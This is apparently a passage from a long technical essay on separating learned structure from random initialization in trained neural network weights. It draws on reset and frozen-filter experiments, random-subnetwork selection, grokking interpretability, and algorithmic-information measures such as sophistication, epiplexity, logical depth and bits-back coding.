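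Layers that can be reset individually can't always be reset together, so the single-layer resets don't show that most of the learning in such a network is superfluous. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually ambient layers of a deep network at once, it performed badly. With a better choice of layers, such as every second one, they could reset about half of them together. The network can apparently make up for a missing update in one layer as long as enough of the other updates remain.

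They also trained residual networks with most blocks frozen at their starting values, and others with those blocks removed. In both cases, only the first block of each stage and the layers before and after the stages were trained. The table gives error rates on new images. The column for single resets shows averages over the blocks.

| Network and data | Fully trained | One block re-initialized | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed |
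|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

On CIFAR-10, keeping the frozen blocks worked no better than removing them. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, keeping them lowered ResNet-152's error by almost six points compared with removal, so the blocks were useful in that network even though they still had their random starting values. In ResNet-50, however, keeping them raised the error by about three points.

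### Networks that train only a few weights

Rosenfeld and Tsotsos made the same comparison inside each layer. A convolutional layer consists of filters, small sets of weights that each scan the image for one pattern. They trained a fixed fraction of the filters in every layer, along with the final classification layer, and left the other filters at their random starting values. To measure what the random filters contribute, they compared this network with a control in which they set the untrained filters to zero.

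| Network | Filters trained | Accuracy with the rest random | Accuracy with the rest zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 10% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Wide residual network | 40% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| DenseNet | 10% | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| DenseNet | 40% | 93.3% | 92.5% |

These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 after full training runs. The wide residual network reached about 96.2% with all its filters trained. The random filters helped most when the trained part was small. In the DenseNet with 10% trained, which had about 90,000 trainable weights, they cut the error from 17.9% to 11.3%. With 40% trained, they added less than a percentage point of accuracy.

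A random filter computes an arbitrary feature of its input, which may be useful to a later trained filter, and the trained filters could use the outputs of all the random ones. This probably also explains why, in their short training runs, training some filters completely worked better than training a few of the incoming weights of every filter. The second method leaves most of each filter's incoming weights fixed at random values.

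In the zero control, the wide residual network reached 91.5% without any random filters, so most of its accuracy came from the few filters it had learned. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos take the results mainly as evidence that popular networks have far more weights than they need. On a harder task with 200 kinds of object, training 10% of the filters gave 21.8% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for training all of them.

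### Networks made by selection

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, trained no weights at all. They searched for a good subnetwork inside a random network, by deciding which weights to keep and setting the rest to zero. Each weight gets a score, and each layer keeps the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 30%. Training changes only the scores. For the weight w from unit u to unit v, the rule is

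$$s \leftarrow s - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w,$$

where L is the loss, I_v the total input to unit v, Z_u the output of unit u, and α a learning rate. The product Z_u w is what the connection contributes, or would contribute, to unit v. If this contribution pushes I_v in the direction that lowers the loss, the score rises. Connections outside the current selection also receive updates, so they can enter it later.

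On ImageNet, the method found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that classified 73.3% of new images correctly. The subnetwork kept 20.6 million of about 69 million weights. After ordinary training, a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights reaches the same accuracy, and the full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%.

The distribution of the random values mattered. The 73.3% came from weights that had the same size within each layer and differed only in their random signs. When Ramanujan and colleagues drew the weights from a bell curve instead, the figure was 68.0%.

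Aladago and Torresani (2021), in *Slot Machines*, kept every connection but limited each one to K fixed random values. Each value has a score, and the scores determine which one the network uses. A small digit classifier on MNIST reached 97.0% accuracy with two options per connection and 98.2% with eight, whereas a single random value per connection gives about 10%. On CIFAR-10, a network with six convolutional layers did better with eight options per connection than with ordinary training. The larger VGG-19 reached 91.7%, compared with 92.6% for ordinary training.

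Every number in these networks is a starting value, so comparing them with W0 would reveal no learned numbers. Training added the selection of which values to use. Choosing 30% of a large set of weights takes up to 0.88 bits per weight, or about 60 million bits for the Wide ResNet-50. Choosing among eight values takes up to 3 bits per connection. These are upper limits, because many selections may work equally well, but the selection could still hold a lot of learned information.

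The selection also changes the distribution of the weights, although no individual value changes. Aladago and Torresani drew their values uniformly, and as training went on the network increasingly selected large ones.

These networks can classify images because training selects which random values to use. As the number of options, K, grows, this selection becomes much like ordinary training with coarse rounding. In one test, all connections in a layer, or even in the whole network, shared the same K random values. This failed for K = 2 but worked fairly well for larger K. With enough options, then, it matters little which random numbers are drawn before training. The trained network, however, depends completely on the ones selected, and replacing them with new draws would probably reduce it to guessing.

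### A network whose algorithm is known

The experiments so far measure accuracy, which can show that a part of the weights matters but not what it computes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer in enough detail to identify what parts of its weights compute. Its task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with P = 113 hours, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must choose their modular sum, c, from 113 possibilities.

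The network solves this with rotations. For a whole number k, it represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/P, a point on a circle. The number k is a frequency, since it sets how often the point goes around the circle as a runs from 0 to 112. The attention and feedforward layers multiply these sines and cosines to obtain those of the combined angle 2πk(a + b)/P. The output layers then give each candidate c a score built from

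$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{P}\right),$$

which is 1 for the correct answer and smaller for every other.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1. The network in the main experiment uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because the five waves peak together only at the correct answer.

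A Fourier transform rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of such waves, so Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of the network lay in each frequency. The map from the feedforward neurons to the output scores is a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns. They approximated it using only the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies, and the Frobenius norm of the remainder was less than 0.55% of the full matrix's norm. Ten lists of 512 numbers, one for each sine and cosine, are therefore enough to closely approximate the matrix's 57,856 entries.

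This trained matrix has no large random bulk left. The ten lists may still contain accidental results of initialization, such as which neuron corresponds to which frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by removing frequencies. The network did no better than chance without the key frequencies, but slightly better than before when only the others were removed. They also replaced the network's output scores with the best-fitting sum of the five cosine terms. The loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the explanation left out had been making the predictions slightly worse.

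### What the clean-up removes

The same network shows how such a residue can disappear. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after removing every frequency except the key ones, so it shows how well the general algorithm works alone. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies, so it shows how well the network performs without that algorithm. Both changed gradually before the jump in accuracy.

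These measures divide training into three phases. The network first memorizes the training pairs. It then forms the general algorithm while the memorized answers are still there. In the last phase, clean-up, weight decay removes the memorizing components and accuracy on new pairs rises sharply. Without regularization such as weight decay, grokking did not occur.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a later analysis of two-layer networks, also describes grokking as three stages and finds that weight decay prunes the frequencies that the final algorithm doesn't use.

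The word "noise" is misleading for what the clean-up removes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), in its summary of this work, describes the general algorithm as hampered by "'noise' from the memorized algorithm". That noise consists of learned answers to particular training pairs. The Fourier explanation does not account for these answers, but they let the network fit its training data before the general algorithm existed.

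The training recipe gives an independent reason to think that little of it was leftover initialization. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and an unusually strong weight decay of 1, so each step shrank the existing weights by 0.1%. By the earlier decay formula, the share of W0 left after t steps is about e^(−t/1000), which gives 37% after 1,000 steps, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. The original random values had almost vanished by the time accuracy on new pairs rose.

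Random batches can't be the source either, since every step used the full training set. The starting weights may still have influenced which features the memorizing components used, but gradients must have kept rebuilding those components as weight decay shrank them. Once the general algorithm makes the training loss small, gradients rebuild them less. A component that gradients no longer rebuild shrinks to 1% of its size in about 4,600 steps, which is consistent with a clean-up lasting thousands of steps.

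This network is a favourable case because its task has an exact, compact solution and its weight decay was ten times the common setting of 0.1. The image networks of Zhang and colleagues, trained mostly without weight decay, kept their starting values and came to depend on them.

### Splitting trained weights into components

The Fourier analysis worked because its authors found the right set of waves for one task. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find a network's parts without knowing the task's mathematics in advance. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an attribution-based version in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed with a stochastic version later that year. Both write the trained weights as a sum,

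$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C,$$

and look for simple components of which the network needs only a few for any one input. The attribution-based method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then keeps the components that contribute most and requires them to reproduce the network's behaviour.

In the stochastic method, each component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. For each input, an auxiliary function assigns every component an importance g between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1, and the network's output should stay nearly the same. A penalty pushes the importances toward zero, so a component keeps a high importance only if the output for that input depends on it.

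Because the components must add up to W, these methods can't discard leftover initialization. If it has no effect on behaviour, it can go into components with low importance on every input. If later layers rely on it, as they did in the MNIST network, shrinking it changes the output, so the method must include it in the mechanism. The method therefore sorts weights by what they do, whatever their origin. However, its random multipliers test typical combinations of unimportant components and could miss a rare harmful one.

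The 2025 papers tested both methods on small artificial networks, such as one that compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The researchers knew in advance which components the methods should find, so these networks are a good test of whether the methods recover known mechanisms. They are a much weaker test of how the methods would divide a large model's weights between mechanism and leftover initialization.

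## Formal ways to separate structure from randomness

Each test so far targets a particular kind of structure, such as outlying singular values, waves of a few frequencies, or simple components. Algorithmic information theory defines a pattern more generally, as anything that allows a computer program to describe an object in fewer bits. If this works, one could define the structured part of a weight matrix without deciding beforehand what the structure looks like.

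### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Stored weights are a bit string, so they have a Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter added, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x.

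A very short program can print a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs are shorter than n − c bits, and each outputs at most one string, so the fraction of n-bit strings with a program that short is less than 2⁻ᶜ. For c = 10, that is less than one in a thousand.

A string of coin flips therefore almost certainly has close to the highest possible complexity, although it has no structure to explain. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi compare such a string with a record of the positions of planets. A short description of that record has one part for the laws of gravity and another for the particular measurements, and a measure of structure should count only the first part.

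### Two-part codes

A two-part code makes this split explicit. It first describes a set S that contains x, and then gives the position of x in a list of the set's members. The total length is

$$K(S) + \log_2 |S| .$$

The set expresses a regularity, and the position supplies the remaining details. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, illustrate this with a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time. To describe 1,000 tosses, one can give the number of ones, which takes about 10 bits, and then the sequence's position among all sequences with that number of ones, which takes about 913. The total is less than 1,000 because the code uses the coin's bias.

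The set can be too broad or too narrow. The set of all 1,000-bit strings is too broad to capture the bias. The set that contains only x leaves no details unspecified, but its description includes every chance outcome of the tosses as part of the regularity.

### One string under four definitions

Let x be a 1,000-bit string of 500 zeros followed by 500 coin flips. Let a be the overhead of describing a simple set, perhaps a few dozen bits, which varies too little between sets to matter here. The shortest program for x prints 500 zeros and then a stored copy of the flips, so its length, K(x), is about a + 500 bits.

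| Set containing x | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | a | 1,000 | a + 1,000 |
| Strings with as many ones as x (about 250) | a + 10 | 806 | a + 816 |
| Strings that start with 500 zeros | a | 500 | a + 500 |
| Strings that start with 500 zeros and the first 100 flips of x | a + 100 | 400 | a + 500 |
| Only x | a + 500 | 0 | a + 500 |

The second row describes x as tosses of a biased coin. This description captures a real regularity, the shortage of ones, but not their positions.

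In the early 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed a function that summarizes such tables, now called the structure function:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2|S| : x\in S,\; K(S)\le\alpha\}.$$

The Kolmogorov structure function gives the size, in bits, of the smallest set that contains x and has a description of at most α bits. For the example, it drops to 500 once α reaches a. Each further bit of description then shortens the position of x within the set by one bit, until the function reaches zero at α = a + 500. Vereshchagin and Vitányi identify the meaningful information in x with the simplest set for which the lengths of the set's description and the position of x add up to K(x). Here, that set is the strings that start with 500 zeros. More complex sets only add noise to the description, which is a formal version of overfitting.

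Sophistication, which Koppel introduced in 1988, is the length of the first part alone. Koppel described the regularity by a program P instead of a set, and the details by an input D for which P outputs x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest P for which the combined length of P and D exceeds K(x) by no more than a chosen tolerance. P must stop on every input. Otherwise, P could always be a general interpreter with the shortest program for x as D, and no string would have any structure. Antunes and Fortnow later studied a version for finite strings. The sophistication of the example is about a, for any tolerance well below 500 bits.

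Effective complexity, proposed by Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd in 1996, uses a probability distribution in place of the set. The best distribution for x fixes the first 500 bits at zero and makes each remaining bit 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome, is 500. The effective complexity is the length of the distribution's description, again about a. Semenov and colleagues explain that replacing distributions with sets changes such lengths by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

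The new measures correct the fault in Kolmogorov complexity by leaving out a string's random bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of 1,000 zeros is a few dozen bits, that of x is about 500 bits higher, and that of 1,000 coin flips is about 1,000 bits. But all three have a sophistication of at most a few dozen bits. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) likewise places a string's meaning in its structural part and measures the amount of meaning by that part's size.

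### Starting weights come from a short seed

These definitions cause problems when applied to neural networks because the starting weights are pseudorandom. A generator computes them from a short seed. In the software library JAX, for example, the generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

An initial weight matrix W0 of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, at 32 bits each, takes 537 million bits. The pseudorandom number generator's code, the matrix's shape and a 64-bit seed determine all of them and would fit in perhaps tens of thousands. For an observer with unlimited computing power, W0 is therefore hardly random.

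The same applies to the trained weights, which the training program, the data and the seed describe exactly if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. The seed also fixes the order of the batches, so much of the training noise is no more random than W0. ARC's post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a seed are enough to specify its tens of millions of weights.

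For language models, the description is short only for someone who already has the training data. Each of Suzuki and colleagues' billion-parameter models would take up 16 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. Their 100 billion training tokens, at about 16 bits each, take up 1.6 trillion bits, a hundred times as much. Compression could shorten the text several times over, but not by the factor of 100 needed to match the size of the weights.

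Even where the description is short, it doesn't show how much of the network is structure. Someone can use it to recreate the weights by rerunning the training, but it doesn't explain what any of them do.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't distinguish leftover initialization from learned content, since the same short program produces both. Suppose W0 came from a physical noise source instead of a pseudorandom generator. Its Kolmogorov complexity would jump from tens of thousands of bits to hundreds of millions. But if the generator was of cryptographic quality, the network would train equally well from either source. Training is an efficient computation, so a measurable difference in its results would provide an efficient way to tell the generator's output from true noise. Kolmogorov complexity therefore depends heavily on the source of W0, even when the source makes no difference to how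 well the network trains.

A two-part code, which describes a set and then picks one member of it, doesn't solve the problem either. One possible set contains every network that the training procedure could produce from a 64-bit seed. Describing this set takes the program and the data, and choosing one network from it takes 64 bits. The "noise" in this code is the seed, not the millions of leftover numbers in the weights that interest researchers. A more useful code would describe a set of typical trained networks without running the training.

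### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, deal with pseudorandom numbers by limiting the observer's computing time. Let X be a random string of n bits, and T a limit on the number of computing steps. The allowed models are programs P that, within this limit, can both calculate the probability of any given string and generate random strings with those probabilities. In a code designed for P, a string with probability P(x) takes log₂ 1/P(x) bits, so a string with probability 1/8 takes three. The best model P* is the one that minimizes

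$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

where |P| is the length of the program. The two terms, for the best model, are the definitions:

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P^*(X)\big].$$

S_T is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures structure. H_T is the time-bounded entropy and measures what remains unpredictable.

For strings with 500 zeros followed by 500 coin flips, the epiplexity is about a and the time-bounded entropy is about 500 bits. Replacing the coin flips with the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed lowers the ordinary entropy to 128 bits, because only the seed varies. But a model without the seed can't predict the output in any feasible time, so the time-bounded entropy stays near 500 bits and the epiplexity stays near a.

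Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a generator G that stretches a random seed U of k bits to n bits, and for observers limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length),

$$n-2-n\varepsilon(k) < H(G(U)) \le n+c,\qquad S(G(U)) \le c+n\varepsilon(k).$$

Here c is a constant, and ε(k) is the advantage an efficient test can have in distinguishing the generator's output from true random bits. For a secure generator, ε(k) shrinks faster than any power of 1/k.

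The proof starts from the fact that any model can save t or more bits on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of all n-bit strings. If a model did this noticeably more often on the generator's output, it would give an efficient test for detecting the generator, and by assumption no such test exists. A model can therefore save only about a bit on average on the generator's output. The simplest model, which treats all strings as equally likely, already gives a total length of n plus a constant, so a longer program doesn't help.

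Averaging over seeds matters in this definition because any single pseudorandom string has a short, fast program, namely the generator with the seed written into it. The string would therefore still count as simple under time-limited Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues also show that sophistication stops being useful under a time limit, because it is below the same constant for every string. P can be an interpreter that runs whatever program it receives as D and cuts it off when the time is up. This P stops on every input, as Koppel required, and works for every string.

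Under this definition, the starting weights W0 are almost entirely random to an observer without the seed, while an observer who has it can quickly recompute W0 and has no uncertainty about it. Some commonly used generators don't meet the cryptographic standard, so the theorem is an idealization for them.

Weights that are random in this sense can still be indispensable, as Zhang and colleagues showed by resetting layers. These definitions measure how predictable the weights are, so finding out whether the network depends on them requires interventions.

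### How to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models. Storing a network's weights directly would greatly overstate its information content, particularly for a large network trained on little data, so they encode the training process instead, in one of two ways.

Prequential coding imagines a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's predictions, both sides train on it, and they continue with the next piece. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the cost of encoding the same data with the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

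$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big),$$

where Zᵢ is the data at step i, Pᵢ the network at that step, and P_M the final network. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. With random data the loss never falls, and with a simple pattern it falls almost at once, so both give small estimates.

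The subtraction is a heuristic. Both code lengths are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be an upper bound. A program of the estimated length also might not run within the time limit.

Requential coding avoids both problems. A student network learns from synthetic data that a teacher network generates, and each step adds roughly as many bits to the code as the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions. This gives an explicit code with a known running time, but it is typically 2 to 10 times slower to compute than the prequential estimate. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger than requential ones, though the two methods rank datasets similarly.

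Both methods leave out the short, fixed-length description of the architecture, the training algorithm and the random initialization. The receiver can regenerate the initial weights W0 from their seed, so initialization noise adds almost nothing to the estimate, however much of it remains in the final weights.

### What the measurements found

The clearest measurements use cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps.

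| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Maximal | Close to zero |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The three generating programs are equally short, so the differences come entirely from what a learner with limited computing can extract.

A learner may need more structure than the process that generated the data. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells. The network had to learn to infer the hidden cells from the result, which the generating program never does.

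A larger computing budget can also reduce the measured structure. When networks had to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps in one go, epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget. Beyond a certain budget, networks that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think that these networks had found the short rule and were applying it step by step. The amount of structure in such data therefore depends on the computing budget, even for one method of measurement.

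The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or in reverse, with the position first. The position-first order is harder to predict, and it had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. After further training, networks that had seen this order more accurately judged which side was ahead, but were no better at chess puzzles.

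In natural data, structure was a tiny share of the total information. Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small pictures, using networks with up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most structural information, or epiplexity. The pictures had the least, although they had the most information in total, and over 99% of their information was random.

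For larger datasets, they combined prequential coding with published scaling laws, which predict the loss from network size and amount of data. With unlimited computing, but still within these laws, their formula gives an epiplexity of

$$S_\infty=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{1-\beta}$$

for a dataset of D tokens, where β and D₀ describe how fast the loss falls as training data increases. For a trillion tokens of text, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion. The result, converted to bits, is about 90 billion, or 3% of the total information. The constants for 32 by 32 pictures give about 5 billion bits. Since the prequential method tends to overestimate, the true figures may be several times smaller.

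All of these results indicate how much a network could usefully learn from a dataset, but not which of its weights hold what it learned. The estimates also depend on the type of network and the training method, though Finzi and colleagues expect large differences between datasets to remain when these change. High values have less theoretical support. Assuming that certain cryptographic functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow logarithmically with the length of the data.

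### Uncomputability

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Chaitin proved a stronger result in 1974. For any formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. The same limit applies to proofs that a string has high sophistication, so nobody could use sophistication to prove that a particular trained network contains a lot of structure.

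Upper bounds on K(x) are much easier to prove, because any program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length. Semenov and colleagues point out that one can't prove that a sequence came from coin flips, but a short description of the sequence would refute the claim. The same is true of the claim that part of a weight matrix is random.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that a search can also approach the shortest two-part code from above, by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer. But no such procedure exists for measuring how well the best model of a given complexity fits the data. A search could therefore find the right explanation of a network, and we would have no way to certify that it was right.

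### Dependence on the allowed regularities

In 2003 the philosopher James McAllister argued that a string has no unique effective complexity, because the value depends on the criterion used to identify the string's regular part. For real data, the choice of criterion reflects the investigators' interests.

The 1,000-bit example shows how serious this problem is. Consider the set of all strings that some program of at most a + 500 bits outputs within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Describing this set requires an interpreter, a time limit and the number a + 500, and the description barely grows for longer strings. The set has fewer than 2ᵃ⁺⁵⁰¹ members, so locating x in it takes about a + 500 bits. For long strings of this kind, the resulting code is nearly as short as the one that mentions the zeros, but the only information about x in its first part is the length of x's shortest program.

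In *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, Epstein (2024) proves that structure functions are flat for all strings that share little information with the halting sequence, an uncomputable list of which programs eventually stop. Ordinary data should share almost none, so if any set is allowed as a model, nearly every string met in practice has almost no structure. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that structure functions of every possible shape exist, but Epstein's result implies that the strings whose functions have unusual shapes are very exotic. Epstein concludes that two-part codes need restrictions on the models, as in the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose among a given set of candidate models.

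What counts as structure depends on which models are allowed. If the allowed models are low-rank matrices plus independent noise, a learned lookup table with the spectrum of a random matrix will be classified entirely as noise. A richer class of models might include a short description of the table.

Total code length still gives an objective way to compare classes. If one class describes the same weights in far fewer bits, including the bits needed to describe the class itself, it captures regularities that the other doesn't. Epiplexity replaces the choice of class with a time limit and allows every program that runs within it. In practice, its estimates still depend on a class, because they use the neural networks that the researchers chose to train.

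### Where to make the cut

The last three codes in the table for the 1,000-bit string are equally long. Under the theory, the one with the shortest first part is chosen, which is sensible but only a convention. For a string that alternates between 1 and 0, *Meaningful Information* counts the alternating pattern as structure and the number of repetitions as the random part. Counting the number of repetitions as structure would be equally valid and would make a difference of only a few bits. But sophistication also depends on the chosen tolerance, and for some strings a slightly larger tolerance would lower it a great deal.

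A natural rule is to count a regularity as structure only if stating it shortens the rest of the description by more than it costs. In weight matrices this can give odd results. Take the earlier random matrix of width 4,096 with a learned pattern of strength 2. If the noise has variance σ² = 1/4096, removing the pattern shortens the code for the entries by about

$$\frac{2^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}\approx 11{,}800\ \text{bits}.$$

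The pattern consists of two lists of 4,096 numbers, so describing it shortens the code only if each number takes less than about 1.4 bits. Rounding the numbers that coarsely would lose much of the saving, so the code would probably count the pattern as noise. Yet the pattern dominates the layer's response to the input it matches. How much a pattern shortens a code for the weights depends on its numerical size, which can be a poor guide to its effect on the network's behaviour.

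### Short programs that run for a long time

A remaining objection is that sophistication is very low for anything a short program can produce, however long the program runs. AlphaZero's training program is short, so its network must have low sophistication, even though it plays chess better than any human.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, published in full in 1988, measures structure by computing time. The depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The tolerance s is necessary because the shortest program might be slow when another only a bit or two longer is fast, so the running time of the shortest program alone would be misleading. Strings of zeros and strings of coin flips are both shallow, because a short loop quickly prints the first and a program containing a stored copy quickly prints the second. Bennett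 gave DNA as an example of a deep object because it is the product of a very long evolution.

Logical depth distinguishes starting weights from trained ones, which Kolmogorov complexity does not. The starting weights W0 are shallow because their generator runs in moments. AlphaZero's trained network is probably deep, because the short program that produces it takes thousands of hours on specialized chips, and a fast program that prints the weights would be hundreds of millions of bits long.

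However, depth is a single number for the whole network, so it can't show which weights hold the learned part. A network can also be deep without having any useful structure. For example, hashing a seed a trillion times in a row with a secure hash function probably gives a deep result, because no shortcut is known, but the result looks random and has no useful pattern.

Semenov and colleagues describe a theorem that relates depth to sophistication. The curves for the two notions, when suitably plotted, coincide up to a logarithmic error. But the time limits in this theorem are the longest finite running times of programs of a given length, which grow faster than any computable function. On that scale, AlphaZero's training time is negligible, and its network has little depth and little sophistication. With realistic time limits, the results depend on the type of computer, and proofs soon run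 into unsolved problems such as whether P equals NP.

ARC's post suggests describing a network with a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. For AlphaZero, the first would be the training program, and the last could be a printout of the weights. The programs in between would have to save time by containing some of what training discovers, so they might be the best description of the network's structure. ARC presents this as a guess and says it does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example.

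## How many bits training adds to the starting weights

We can't compute the shortest description of a trained network, but we can design a code for its weights and measure the code's length. If the code stores the starting weights as a random seed, which takes perhaps 64 bits, nearly all of its length describes what training changed. The code can be shortened by storing each weight only as precisely as the network's performance requires, or by restricting the change to a small number of patterns.

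### The cost of one weight

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes a hypothetical sender who has the training inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits a trained network and then its errors, so the receiver can work out the correct outputs. This is a two-part code for the outputs, with the network as the regularity.

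Stating every weight to many decimal places wastes bits if the network works equally well with slightly different values. Hinton and van Camp therefore described each weight with a bell curve. Its standard deviation, q, is large if the weight can vary a lot without making the network much worse.

Suppose a weight can take 1,024 values, all equally likely in advance, and any of 64 neighbouring values works equally well. Sending one value takes 10 bits, but the sender can use 6 bits of another message to choose among the 64. Once the receiver knows the correct outputs, they can rerun the same training procedure to find the 64 acceptable values, then recover the 6 bits from which one was sent. The weight itself therefore uses a net 4 bits. This is the bits-back argument, which *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces to Wallace in 1990.

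For bell curves, the net cost has a simple formula. Before training, sender and receiver agree on a prior, a bell curve for where the weight is likely to end up. Hinton and van Camp centred it on zero or fitted it to the trained weights. To measure what training added, one can centre it on the starting value w₀ instead, with standard deviation p. If training moves the weight to w, the cost in bits is

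$$\log_2\frac{p}{q}+\frac{q^2-p^2+(w-w_0)^2}{2p^2\ln 2}.$$

Suppose a weight starts at 0.016, ends at 0.020, and needs a precision of q = 0.002. With a prior centred on the starting value and a standard deviation of p = 0.004, the weight takes 1.2 bits to describe. With a prior centred on zero and the standard deviation of the starting weights, 0.016, it takes 3.4 bits, because the code has to describe the starting value as well as the change.

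For fixed p and q, the number of bits grows with the squared distance from the starting value. Similarly, the bounds in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) grow with distance from initialization.

A weight that hasn't moved adds no bits if it could vary by p without harm. But if it can vary by only a hundredth of p without harm, it adds about 6 bits, because the code must specify that the weight stayed where it was. Using a smaller p for layers that barely move would reduce this number.

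Hinton and van Camp add in a footnote that sending random starting weights takes zero net bits, even without a seed. Before training, any draw from the starting distribution will do, so the sender can use the bits of another message to choose all the starting weights, and the receiver gets every bit back.

### Limits of the bits-back argument

The saving requires the receiver to reconstruct the sender's bell curves, which they can do only with the training targets. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) points out that the saving therefore applies to weights and targets sent together, and that it is unclear whether it is possible for the weights alone.

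The bits used to encode some arbitrary choices are easier to recover. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) considers a network that computes the same function when its weights are rotated. The sender transmits a randomly rotated copy, and the receiver uses a little side information to recover the rotation and the bits that selected it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this kind of redundancy in attention heads. It lengthens a naive code without changing the function the network computes.

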